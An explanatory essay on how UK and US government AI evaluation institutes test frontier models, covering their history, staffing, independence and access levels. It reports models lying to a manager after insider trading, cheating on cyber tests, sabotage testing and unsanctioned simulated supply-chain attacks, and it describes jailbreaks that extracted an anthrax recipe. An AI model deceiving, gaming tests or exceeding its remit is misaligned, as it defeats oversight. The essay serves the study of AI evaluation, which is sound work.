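# How Government-Industry Research Teams Evaluate Fast-Changing AI Risks, and the Limits of Outside Assessment

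## What joint evaluation teams are and what they are asked to judge

A joint evaluation team is a government research group in which specialists from AI companies and universities work with officials to test the most advanced AI models, often before their public release. The two best-known are the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Both date from 2023 and used to be called the "AI Safety Institute", and neither can stop a company from releasing a model.

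Joint evaluation teams mainly study frontier models. GO-Science (2023), the UK government's science office, defined frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that can do many kinds of work and match or exceed the best models of the day. Which models meet this definition changes as the best models improve. A model at the frontier in 2023 is far behind it now, and a test that was difficult for that model may reveal almost nothing about its successors.

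### Why company reports were not enough

The best-known argument for government testing is that AI developers have a conflict of interest. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), Rishi Sunak said that only the organisations developing AI were testing its safety, that competition pushed them to build the best models quickest, and that the country should not rely on them "marking their own homework". The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), the research team he had set up that year, had used the same phrase seven weeks earlier when it called for testing by a neutral third party.

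The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) makes two other arguments, which are probably stronger. The first is that companies' safety research followed no common standard of quality or consistency, and nobody outside could verify the results. Even a scrupulous company's report therefore gave officials little to check or compare. The second, which would hold even if every developer were perfectly honest, is that evaluations touching national security need very sensitive knowledge that only governments hold. Whether a model's advice would help someone build a weapon depends partly on what real weapon-makers find hard, and a state has reasons not to share that knowledge with a software company.

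Sunak wanted to build an understanding of AI inside government before regulating it, asking how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet understand. The new institute's stated mission was to "minimise surprise" from rapid advances in AI.

### Two institutes, many names

The British body has had four names. The government announced it as the Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023, renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce that September, and made it permanent as the AI Safety Institute on 2 November, as the Bletchley Park summit on AI safety closed. By February 2024 it had begun testing models before their release.

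On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, its fourth name. The institute's work changed somewhat, although Kyle said in the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* that it would not. Under the new remit the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech", which leaves little room for tests like one the AI Safety Institute (2024) had published a year earlier. In that test, a language model gave career advice to invented teenagers. It told a teenager who liked French and History to become a diplomat 93% of the time if the parents were affluent, and 13% of the time if they were less so. The institute would now focus on chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks and crime. Kyle (2025) also wrote to the chair of the Commons science committee that he had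 told the institute to test models wherever they came from, "open or closed" (anyone can download an open model). He still allowed for the possibility that risks would come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them.

The American body's purpose shifted further. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced plans to reform the US AI Safety Institute, which was part of his department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the industry's "primary point of contact" in government for testing (NIST, 2025). In its announcement, quoted in ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security*, the department complained of "censorship and regulations" carried out "under the guise of national security". CAISI nonetheless kept testing, and by May 2026 it had completed more than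 40 evaluations, some of them on models that remained unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

In autumn 2026 the centre changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI in general, so the name doesn't describe how capable the tested models are. Most of the centre's published work is still under the name CAISI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page lists the centre's current duties, which include leading unclassified evaluations of "demonstrable risks" such as cyber-attacks and chemical weapons, and checking adversaries' systems for hidden backdoors. Its duties also include guarding American technology against burdensome foreign rules, so the same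 office evaluates American models and defends them abroad.

It is uncertain how much of that work the public will see. ABC News reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) that Congress started asking in August 2026 why the centre had suddenly stopped publishing its reports on particular systems. Guidance on methods is still coming out, including a draft on measuring how much AI helps people carry out harmful tasks, which is open for comments to NIST until 22 February 2027.

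### The joint tests of 2024

The early template for joint evaluation was a pair of exercises in late 2024, in which the US and UK institutes tested the same models in parallel. The first covered an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the second covered OpenAI's o1. MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes' first 'joint' test results* (2024) recorded the Sonnet exercise as the first time the two institutes had shared results of parallel testing before a release. Both times, the institutes had access to the model for a limited period, ran "separate but complementary" tests, and gave the company their findings before the model went public.

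They asked the models questions with known answers, had scientists probe them by hand, and ran them as agents that could use software tools and take many steps towards a goal on their own. For o1, the US side brought in sensitive knowledge by drawing on experts from the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security.

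The main scores come from NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. "Best comparison" is the highest score among the older or rival models that the institutes tested for reference.

| Test | Upgraded Sonnet (Nov) | Best comparison (Nov) | o1 (Dec) | Best comparison (Dec) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US: 40 public hacking challenges | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
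| UK: "apprentice"-level hacking tasks | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| US: improving a machine-learning model | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| UK: software engineering | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| UK: general reasoning | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

The American and British teams got different results when they tested o1's hacking ability, which can happen when teams use different tasks. The model beat every comparison model by at least ten points on the American challenges but trailed the best one by ten on the British challenges.

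The comparison models' scores are more troubling because they shifted between rounds. Every comparison model in December had also been tested in November, when none scored above 36% on the British apprentice tasks. In December the best of them scored 46%. On the American machine-learning tasks, Sonnet scored 57% in November, but the best score in a December comparison group that included Sonnet was 49%. Something had changed between the rounds, perhaps the tasks, the number of runs or the software that turns a model into an agent. The teams did rework that software in December because o1 repeatedly had trouble with its tools and the format of its answers. Whatever the cause, a ten-point gap between two models in this table deserves little weight. NIST warned that smaller differences might fall within the margin of error, and called both sets of findings preliminary.

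Sonnet's biology results depended heavily on its tools. Alone, it scored well below human experts on most of the American multiple-choice questions, but with bioinformatics tools it sometimes beat the experts.

These numbers are all out of date. By December 2025 models were completing about half of the apprentice-level tasks, and one had finished an expert-level task for the first time, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. In spring 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of the AI Security Institute's multi-step attack simulations. The two bodies kept working together after they were renamed. In July 2026 they jointly tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 and found it behind the leading closed American models on hacking.

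### Ability, safeguards and behaviour

Joint teams answer three different questions, and the answers can point in different directions.

One thing joint evaluation teams are asked to judge is what a model can do. Capability evaluations measure this, whether or not the model would do it in ordinary use. In an early example, researchers at the AI Safety Institute tracked language models' accuracy on 101 microbiology questions between 2021 and 2023 and saw it rise from about 5% to 60%.

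Teams are also asked to judge whether a model's safeguards hold. Safeguards are measures, such as trained refusals and filters, meant to stop users from getting harmful help, and the natural way to test them is to attack them. Working with the company Faculty AI in 2023, the institute found that basic prompting broke one model's safeguards immediately. More sophisticated jailbreaks, which are inputs written to get around the refusals, took a couple of hours and were within reach of fairly unskilled people.

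Joint teams are also asked to judge how a model tends to behave when nobody has asked it to do harm. Apollo Research, a partner of the institute, put a language model in charge of a fictional company's share portfolio, told it that insider trading was illegal, put it under pressure with news of looming bankruptcy, and gave it an inside tip. The model bought the shares 70% of the time, and often lied to its manager about it afterwards. The finding was that the model did this without being told to, since it was already clear that a model could place a trade or write a false sentence. The institute called this a demonstration of a single example and said it had no bearing on how often such things happen in real use.

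A model that is very good at refusing harmful requests may still take actions nobody asked for during a harmless task. A criminal who words a request cleverly may also get help from a model with no bad tendencies. Readers of any test report should therefore check which questions the team asked. The 2024 Sonnet exercise covered ability and safeguards, the o1 exercise covered ability alone, and neither had a section on behaviour.

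AISI has since done substantial work in that third area. It has tested whether models would sabotage AI safety research, and in September 2026 it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. In the United States, CAISI's published duties mention covert behaviour only in connection with adversaries' systems.

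### Company, government and independent testers

Companies test their own models first and use the results directly in their own decisions. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says in *Frontier Capability Assessments* that these tests aim to find out whether a model has capabilities that could increase risks to public safety. An updated edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) counted twelve companies that had published such policies by December 2025. The policies METR first studied all relied on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability, set in advance, that should trigger a stated action.

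A government team's results go to the company and to officials, but they don't automatically trigger any action. The company may also leave them out of its own account of the model. In the o1 system card, which describes the model's safety testing, OpenAI mentioned the American and British evaluations but said they were "not included in this report".

METR, a research organisation that specialises in what AI agents can do by themselves, is neither a developer nor a government body. It has no commercial stake in a model and doesn't report to a minister, but it usually has no access to classified intelligence either. All three kinds of tester can examine the same model. Before the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out in June 2024, Anthropic and the UK institute each ran tests, and METR did an initial study of the model's ability to act autonomously, according to Anthropic documentation quoted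 in the forum post *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. The tests by METR and the UK institute count as outside assessments because people who don't work for the developer designed and ran them.

The boundaries between these groups are not strict. METR and Apollo both supplied demonstrations for the UK institute's first summit. In October 2026, Scale AI released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions it built with CAISSI. A Scale executive said in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) that the government chose the subject and contributed knowledge of the risks, while Scale contributed skill in building tests.

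### Informing a decision and certifying a model

The UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published in October 2024, sets out what outside testing is for. Outside testers can check a company's claims without sharing its interests, show developers where their safeguards fail, add to the science of evaluation, and keep governments aware of what is coming. State bodies can also bring national security information to the work. The institute did not list certification, by which it meant giving confident assurance that a system is safe. It thought the science was "too nascent for independent evaluations to act as a 'certification' function".

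Informing means giving a decision-maker a finding, such as that a model solved 18 of 40 hacking challenges. Certifying means vouching for the model, which requires an agreed threshold, a test that reliably identifies any model above it, and somebody with authority to act on the result. In 2024 the institute had only begun to identify thresholds. It said it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to draw out the full ability that a motivated attacker might reach. It took no responsibility for release decisions and called itself a "secondary check".

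The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?*, published in the run-up to the Seoul summit of May 2024, argued that the UK approach was failing to provide appropriate assurance that AI systems are safe. It called for statutory powers and for tests in specific settings alongside sector regulators. Such powers could give evaluators authority and probably better access to models, but they could not supply a test that proves a model lacks a dangerous ability, so the AI Safety Institute's caution on this point is justified. Lutnick conflated checking a model with certifying it as safe in remarks quoted in ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*: "Has someone checked out this model? Is this a safe model?" A joint team can answer the first question, but answering the second would require it to certify the model as safe.

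The British position has softened more in tone than in substance. In a December 2025 press release on AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK government said that the results came from controlled tests and were not "an assessment of real-world AI risks today". This disclaimer is narrower than the 2024 one and does not mention certification. In the same release, the government also referred to "making sure these technologies are safe and reliable", which is more than such tests can do.

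Research by the AI Security Institute (AISI) gives little reason to think the science has matured enough. In July 2026, AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, meaning that a model reached a test's goal by an action that was forbidden or out of scope. The same summer, it showed that raising an agent's computing limit changes the ability a test measures.

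## Staffing a team and protecting its independence

Testing a frontier model takes several kinds of expertise that one person rarely has. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four people at the AI Security Institute trying to make a chatbot explain how to produce anthrax. When they asked for the ingredients, the chatbot refused. They then used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts and eventually got a list of materials and equipment with a step-by-step recipe.

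Machine-learning researchers and engineers do the work of getting an answer like that out of a model. They also run the model and build the software that turns it into an agent. They can't necessarily tell whether the recipe would work, but a microbiologist can. Similarly, an experienced hacker can tell a serious cyber-attack from a toy one. Officials with security clearances add secret knowledge of what real attackers find hard.

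The Frontier AI Taskforce, the institute's predecessor, put AI researchers and national security officials on one advisory board in September 2023. Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award for his work on machine learning, and Paul Christiano, who used to run OpenAI's language-model alignment team, served with the director of the intelligence agency GCHQ and a deputy national security adviser. The taskforce also needed people who could get things done inside government. Its first director, Ollie Ilott, came from the prime minister's private office and had run the Cabinet Office's COVID strategy team.

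### How the UK recruited from industry

When the technology investor Ian Hogarth became the Taskforce's chair in June 2023, its parent department had about 1,500 civil servants and one frontier AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused his PhD to take the job. The team then grew quickly, according to its own progress reports.

| Date | Size of the research team |
| --- | --- |
| June 2023 | 1 researcher with 3 years' experience |
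| September 2023 | 50 years' combined experience |
| October 2023 | 150 years' combined experience |
| February 2024 | 23 new researchers since October |
| May 2024 | more than 30 researchers |
| 2026 | more than 100 technical staff |

Years of experience is an odd measure of a team because one veteran counts for as much as several recent graduates. The Taskforce also counted only experience in frontier AI, so a biologist or a hacker would have added nothing to the total. Later headcounts are easier to interpret. In May 2026, the New York Times put the AI Security Institute at roughly 100 employees. That figure probably leaves some people out, because the institute says it has over 100 technical staff, in addition to its policy, operations and strategy teams.

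The early recruits came from DeepMind, Microsoft and three AI safety research groups: Redwood Research, the Center for AI Safety and the Center for Human Compatible AI. Jade Leung, who had led OpenAI's governance work, joined in October 2023 and later became chief technology officer. Geoffrey Irving, now chief scientist, had led teams at Google Brain, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In the AI Safety Institute's third progress report, Hogarth recalled a potential recruit telling him in July 2023 that he might get some good people but perhaps never someone like Irving. Hiring people like Irving presumably made it easier to hire others.

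Hogarth said the team's hardest challenge had been persuading leading researchers to join the government. Companies offered higher pay, prestige, and the chance to learn from the people building the models. "We can't compete on compensation, but we can compete on mission," he wrote in the Frontier AI Taskforce's second report. Staff below the institute's senior leaders can earn up to £145,000 a year, and many of them gave up multimillion-dollar packages. Some call the job a "tour of duty", so they presumably don't expect to stay.

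The institute could probably afford to pay more than its £145,000 maximum, which seems to reflect what the government will pay an official more than what the institute has to spend. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) gives the American centre's budget as $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's. That puts the British budget near $80 million, or £60 million. Paying 100 technical staff the maximum would take £14.5 million, about a quarter of that.

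Figures for the institute's total funding are harder to use because the press reports don't give the period they cover. The New York Times reported £360 million of government backing, which would last about six years at £60 million a year. In October 2026 the government announced an additional £120 million, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

The leadership has changed too. Adam Beaumont, formerly GCHQ's chief AI officer, was interim director in May 2026. By the end of November the institute had two directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, according to their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). Leung left her full-time post at the end of September and became vice-chair, so she remains available to advise.

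### CAISI's money, directors and borrowed experts

The American centre has far less money. Its entire $10 million would pay about 50 people at the top British salary and leave nothing for computing, offices or outside specialists.

It has also struggled to keep a director. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, then replaced him within days. Accounts differ on whether he had started. The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026) reports that he was still going through onboarding, while NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* reports that he left less than a week after taking office. NDTV also cites reports that the administration, which was in a dispute with Anthropic, forced him out because he had worked there. The department told The Daily Signal only that it had decided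 to move in a different direction.

If those reports are right, the case is a poor example of managing a conflict of interest. An official who used to work for a company might favour it, and the usual remedy is to keep that official out of decisions about the company. Dropping Burns because the government was quarrelling with Anthropic would have protected the administration's position and deprived the centre of a director who knew how two of the leading labs work.

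His replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. He resigned in July after about three months, and the administration gave no reason. Arvind Raman, who had become NIST director on 30 June, took over as acting head, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. In November the centre still had no permanent director.

CAISI makes up for its small size by drawing on experts from other agencies. In November 2024 its predecessor set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, a standing group of experts from across the federal government who work together on research and testing. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the National Institutes of Health as members. The Defense Department's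 members included its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, according to Defense One's *NIST sets up new task force on AI and national security* (2024). Ten national laboratories also joined, including the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL, 2024). The group had grown further by May 2026.

TRAINS gives a small office access to nuclear scientists, intelligence analysts and medical researchers it could never hire, and keeps the secrets inside government. But these experts have other employers. When CAISI asks the NSA for help with a test, the NSA decides how much of its analysts' time to spend on it.

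Staffing would matter even more if testing became compulsory. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reviews a proposed framework that would require CAISI to evaluate models before release but let developers ship if CAISI missed the deadline. If CAISI lacked the staff to finish on time, developers could release models without a completed evaluation.

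### Hiring, borrowing and joint research

Direct hiring gives a government the most control. An employee can work on sensitive material for years, answers to the team rather than to an outside firm, and leaves behind code and trained colleagues. Direct hiring can also be quick. The Taskforce went from one researcher to a working team in 11 weeks, although it had the prime minister's backing and a summit to prepare for. The main drawbacks are expense and lost continuity. Direct hiring also brings in people who have friends at, and perhaps shares in, the companies they will test.

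Secondments and contracts are faster still, because the outside team already exists. By October 2023, when the Taskforce was only 18 weeks old, it had 11 partner organisations. Two founders of the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, joined on secondment to develop tests of social effects. Yarin Gal became research director while remaining an associate professor at Oxford.

Some of these partners had also worked with the developers. ARC Evals, the non-profit that later became METR, had tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic before the Taskforce engaged it. That experience made it an attractive partner but also raised the question of how much it depended on those companies' cooperation. Using contractors also makes secrecy harder to maintain. A contractor who helps design a test of weapons knowledge either needs a clearance or has to work without the classified part, and still knows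 what the test contains after the work ends.

The American centre's arrangement with Scale AI, a company that builds evaluations for public and private customers, is closer to joint research. They work under a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), which lets federal bodies and companies pool their efforts. The partners announced the agreement in February 2025 and published their first benchmark, DualChem, 20 months later, a long time in this field. Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, told FedScoop that analysing the results and making policy had to remain the government's job. He also said that Scale could "easily" build more such tests in any field the government cared about. He is probably right, but his company has a commercial interest in the claim.

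Joint research is the closest form of cooperation with a developer. The two parties usually sign a memorandum of understanding, which states what they intend to do together. The AI Security Institute announced a research memorandum with Google DeepMind in December 2025. In May 2026 it announced a partnership with Microsoft on evaluating high-risk capabilities, testing safeguards and making society more resilient to AI.

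The New York Times reported that the institute's researchers don't receive information about how companies train their top models. Such agreements can help them learn some of this by working alongside a developer's scientists. But Microsoft's partnership covers safeguard testing, so the company is helping with the science that the institute would use to judge Microsoft's own products. A team in that position may find it awkward to publish a harsh result about its partner, and it may have to agree to keep some of what it learns confidential.

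Much more limited agreements can also involve secrecy. NIST's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave it access to major new models before and after release but did not provide for any public transparency about the testing, as the Congressional Research Service noted in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

A team is probably safest if its own employees make the judgments and its partners build tools and supply specialist knowledge. This requires enough employees, so CAISI has much less choice than its British counterpart.

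### Conflicts of interest

Hogarth was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake to avoid a conflict of interest after joining the Taskforce. He told The New York Times that the choice had been "expensive". Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and, according to the newspaper in May 2026, could soon be worth $900 billion. With that much money at stake, an evaluator's independence should not depend on good character alone.

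Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce promised in 2023 that all appointments would comply with its department's normal conflicts-of-interest policy. It also said that the standard business appointment rules, which cover the jobs officials take after leaving government, would apply at the end of appointees' terms. It did not explain how either set of rules would apply to this unusual workforce. For example, it did not say whether a researcher must sell shares in a former employer, or whether someone from OpenAI may lead a test of an OpenAI model. Hogarth described his sale as his own decision, which suggests that no rule required it.

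Keeping people away from tests of their former employers is difficult because there are only a handful of leading developers and senior researchers move between them. Irving has worked for both Google and OpenAI, so a strict rule would exclude the chief scientist from a large part of the institute's work. A weaker rule could let these researchers design methods and advise on technique while someone else approves the findings about their former employer.

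Future employers may be a bigger problem than past ones. If evaluators join the institute for only a limited time, the companies it tests are an obvious place to work next, and they can pay many times as much. An evaluator who hopes to work at a lab in two years has a reason to stay on good terms with it now. Restrictions on later jobs would reduce that temptation but make it harder to recruit people who already accept a large pay cut to join.

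There is some evidence that the British institute has stayed independent of the companies it tests. It has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, according to The New York Times, and it published unflattering results on GPT-6 Astra's behaviour. The first is weaker evidence than it seems, because companies benefit from hearing about their weaknesses in private. Xander Davies, who leads the institute's red team (the group that attacks models to find their weaknesses), said that companies strengthen their systems with its help. A better test of independence is whether the institute will publish an embarrassing result or tell ministers that a release looks unwise. It keeps much of its research private, so outsiders can only partly judge this.

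Relying on companies' goodwill affects the whole organisation, including staff with no personal conflict of interest. In April 2026 the institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos model for safety testing, and a company that grants such access can presumably withhold it next time. Auditors hired by a company are in an even weaker position, because the company can dismiss them.

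Governments also accept help from the companies they test. OpenAI and Anthropic will give a British biosecurity initiative up to £200 million in credits for using their models, according to Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns*. None of that goes to the AI Security Institute, but it could exceed the £120 million of new money the institute got in the same package, and ministers may be reluctant to upset the companies providing it. In the United States, OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. The centre plainly needs both, but accepting them would raise less suspicion if someone else had made the request.

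A team that is independent of companies may still not be independent of politicians. Until September 2026, Leung was both the institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI. According to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), she worked on economic growth as adviser, and the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, credited her with establishing AI Growth Zones across the country. Her dual role gave the institute's findings a direct route to the prime minister, but it also meant that the same person was helping to attract the AI industry and to look for faults in its products.

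Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI's staff recently began reporting informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the administration could alter or mute findings in deference to the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre prominence and money. Both could be right. Because the centre has stopped publishing its reports on particular systems, outsiders would have trouble noticing if a finding had changed as it moved up the chain of command.

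### Separating the standard-setter from the judge

Even a team with no commercial ties can make mistakes, and someone else has to be able to catch them. Mingyan (Iris) Liu argues this in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (October 2026). She criticizes Executive Order 14409, which set up a classified process for assessing models' hacking abilities. A small group of national security bodies builds the benchmark. The director of the NSA helps set that standard and also makes the final decision on which models meet it.

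Liu objects that this concentrates authority without any outside validation. The people who apply the benchmark also chose it, and if it measures the wrong thing, nobody else with the relevant expertise can see the error. The NSA shares the drafting with other agencies, but they are all inside the same classified process. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* contrasts this with drug approval and vehicle safety, where the government publishes criteria and keeps records that courts, journalists or independent experts can eventually review.

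As a remedy, she proposes that the Defense Department designate qualified federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs) as third-party assessors. FFRDCs are research organisations that work for a sponsoring agency under long-term agreements. Her candidates include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and units of MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses, all of which have worked on AI and cybersecurity. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision.

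These centres are attractive because they can handle secrets and their agreements restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. The Institute for Security and Technology has argued that, with only about five frontier labs to cover, assessment by the government itself could be faster and more independent than building a market of private assessors. Most of that criticism of private assessors doesn't apply to Liu's centres, since they already exist and developers don't pay them.

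These centres are less independent of the agency they are supposed to check. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which would choose the assessors under Liu's plan and already has them under contract. A centre might hesitate to tell an important customer that its benchmark is wrong. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* separately proposes a centre of this type for the Commerce Department. That would put more distance between the assessor and the NSA but would require building a new institution.

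Liu concedes that placing an assessor between the developers and the deciding agencies takes extra time and resources. She considers this manageable because the centres already have contracts, secure facilities and technical staff. That avoids the delay of setting them up, but assessing each model would still take time. Under the order, participating developers give the government a model for up to 30 days before its first release to selected partners, and a second team would need some of those days. A centre could, however, check the benchmark itself before any model arrived.

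## Obtaining access to the model, information and time

Before a joint team can test anything, it has to agree with the developer on what the developer will provide. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) divides this into access to the model, information about it, and time. The paper is based on public information, mainly published evaluation reports, so its account of current practice leaves out anything that companies and testers have kept private.

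Evaluators make different kinds of mistakes depending on whether they lack access to the model, information or time, and more of one only partly makes up for less of another. For example, a tester who can only ask the model questions and read its answers will find it very hard to detect backdoors (hidden behaviours that only a particular input triggers), even with the complete training data.

### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

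A team without access before release has to use the public product like any other customer. Refusals and filters interfere with its tests, usage limits cap the number of questions it can ask, and the public is already exposed to any danger the team finds.

Black-box access lets the team send inputs to the model and read its outputs before release. In Charnock and colleagues' classification, it can include the model's raw chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering), copies of the model from earlier in training, the ability to switch off filters, and a "helpful-only" version that the developer has not trained to refuse harmful requests.

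The helpful-only version, one kind of reduced-safeguard version, is very important for measuring ability. A model that refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent may or may not be able to do so, and a team that counts the refusal as a failure may record a false negative. Reading the chain of thought helps to tell the two cases apart, but removing the refusals is more reliable. NIST said in May 2026 that developers "frequently" gave CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards, which suggests that they don't always do so. A team also needs the version that customers will get, because a score from the helpful-only version doesn't show how easily an ordinary user could obtain the same answer.

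Even without refusals, black-box testing depends on luck. If a model gives a dangerous answer to a question once in 10,000 tries, a team would need to ask the question about 30,000 times to have a 95% chance of seeing that answer. No team can do that for every question worth asking, and the result also depends on how well the team words its prompts.

Grey-box access makes this kind of estimate much less work. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Log-probabilities are the logarithms of these probabilities. A tester can add them up along a particular answer to calculate how likely the model is to give exactly that answer, without waiting for it to appear. However, a dangerous answer can be worded in many ways, and the sum covers only one of them.

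Grey-box access can also let the team fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples the team chooses. Safety training sometimes hides knowledge without removing it, and a little more training can bring the knowledge back. Fine-tuning therefore gives a better estimate of what a determined attacker could get out of the model. It is especially relevant if customers will be able to fine-tune or download the model. Grey-box access can also let the team control how the model picks its next token, view some of its internal activity, and see how the filters that screen its inputs and outputs respond.

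With white-box access, the team can read and alter the model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. It can use gradients, which show how a small change in an input or a parameter would change the output, to search directly for inputs that cause bad behaviour. It can also retrain the model towards any objective and attack the filters separately from the model. Researchers have also used activations to look for signs that a model is lying or deliberately underperforming on a test.

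Charnock and colleagues think white-box access gives the most accurate results, and they are probably right. But the evidence comes from open models. As of January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box methods on a closed one. One can reasonably guess that these methods would reveal as much about the largest closed models, but nobody outside the companies has been able to check.

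### Information about the model

Charnock and colleagues sort the useful information into four kinds: training data, the set-up in which customers will use the model, the company's own test results, and safeguards.

Evaluators can miss risks when they lack details about a model's training data. For example, a developer might remove virology papers from the data but catch only the ones in English. If an outside team hears only that virology was excluded, it may decide to spend its time elsewhere. With a breakdown by language, the team would know to ask its questions in Russian or Chinese too. Charnock and colleagues include such a breakdown in their middle level of disclosure, but no frontier company appeared to have given outside evaluators more than the most basic level, which covers details such as the topics included and excluded.

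The customer set-up includes the system prompt, the instructions that a developer places ahead of every conversation. A model may fail to answer a dangerous question because of a line in the system prompt rather than a lack of knowledge. The set-up also includes the model's tools and agent software, so a team that tests with worse software than customers will have may underestimate the risk.

Seeing a company's own test results lets outsiders compare them with their own and spot misleading claims. For example, a company might report only the scores it got with safeguards on, which would make the model look less dangerous than it would be once somebody found a jailbreak. How much companies share varies a lot. OpenAI once gave METR an attestation, a statement that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. This was better than nothing, but METR had to take OpenAI's word for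 it. In autumn 2026, Anthropic gave METR much more access, letting it work from internal data.

The government teams have been given more access to safeguards than to training data. OpenAI and Anthropic have given AISI and CAISI several versions of their filters, and details such as how the safeguards fit together, the scores the filters produce and the weaknesses the companies already knew about. The companies benefit from sharing this, because a tester who knows where a filter is weak can help fix it. They gain much less from telling outsiders what is in the training data, which may explain why they have shared so little of it.

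### Time to test

Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025, though elsewhere in the paper they give the figure as one week, the same as for Claude Sonnet 4. They argue that evaluators with three weeks or less can run existing benchmarks and try well-known attacks, but usually can't design new tests, build software suited to the model, or rerun tests that failed.

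The need for enough time is easy to underrate. In the joint tests of 2024, the teams could rework their agent software when o1 struggled with it. A team with two days left might have to report the low score without fixing the software, and readers would mistake a fault in the software for a limit of the model.

Reruns also matter because results from a small number of attempts can differ by chance. In spring 2026 AISI tested two versions of Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated attack on a company network, which has 32 steps and would take human experts about 20 hours. The earlier version finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and the later one in 6 of 10, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. If the two versions were equally good, the later one would still come out at least that far ahead nearly one time in five. The later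 version probably was better, since it also completed an industrial simulation that the earlier one had never completed, but ten attempts each on one test would be weak evidence on their own.

The two versions of Mythos Preview also illustrate a problem with longer testing windows. Developers keep changing a model until shortly before release, so a team that starts a month early may test a version noticeably different from the one released. A longer window is most useful if the developer also provides the final version for a shorter round of checks.

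Officials have been more willing to confirm that they tested a 2026 model than to say how long they had it. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a minister telling the House of Lords in June 2026 that AISI was one of only a handful of organisations with access to both Mythos and Fable, another Anthropic model, before release. In September, a Cabinet Office spokesperson said that AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra "only last week", before its public release. Unfortunately, neither said how many days AISI had. The length of access is one of the easiest facts to publish and one of the most helpful for judging how far to trust a clean result.

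Time also affects how useful the other kinds of access are. Log-probabilities can partly make up for a short window, because the team needs fewer samples to get a steady estimate. Detailed information is less useful in a short window, because a team with four days may never finish reading it. White-box methods take even longer. Extra days only help a team that has enough people to use them, which is a constraint for an office as small as CAISI.

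### Three access levels

Charnock and colleagues combine the three parts into access levels, AL1 to AL3, each of which adds to the one before.

| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
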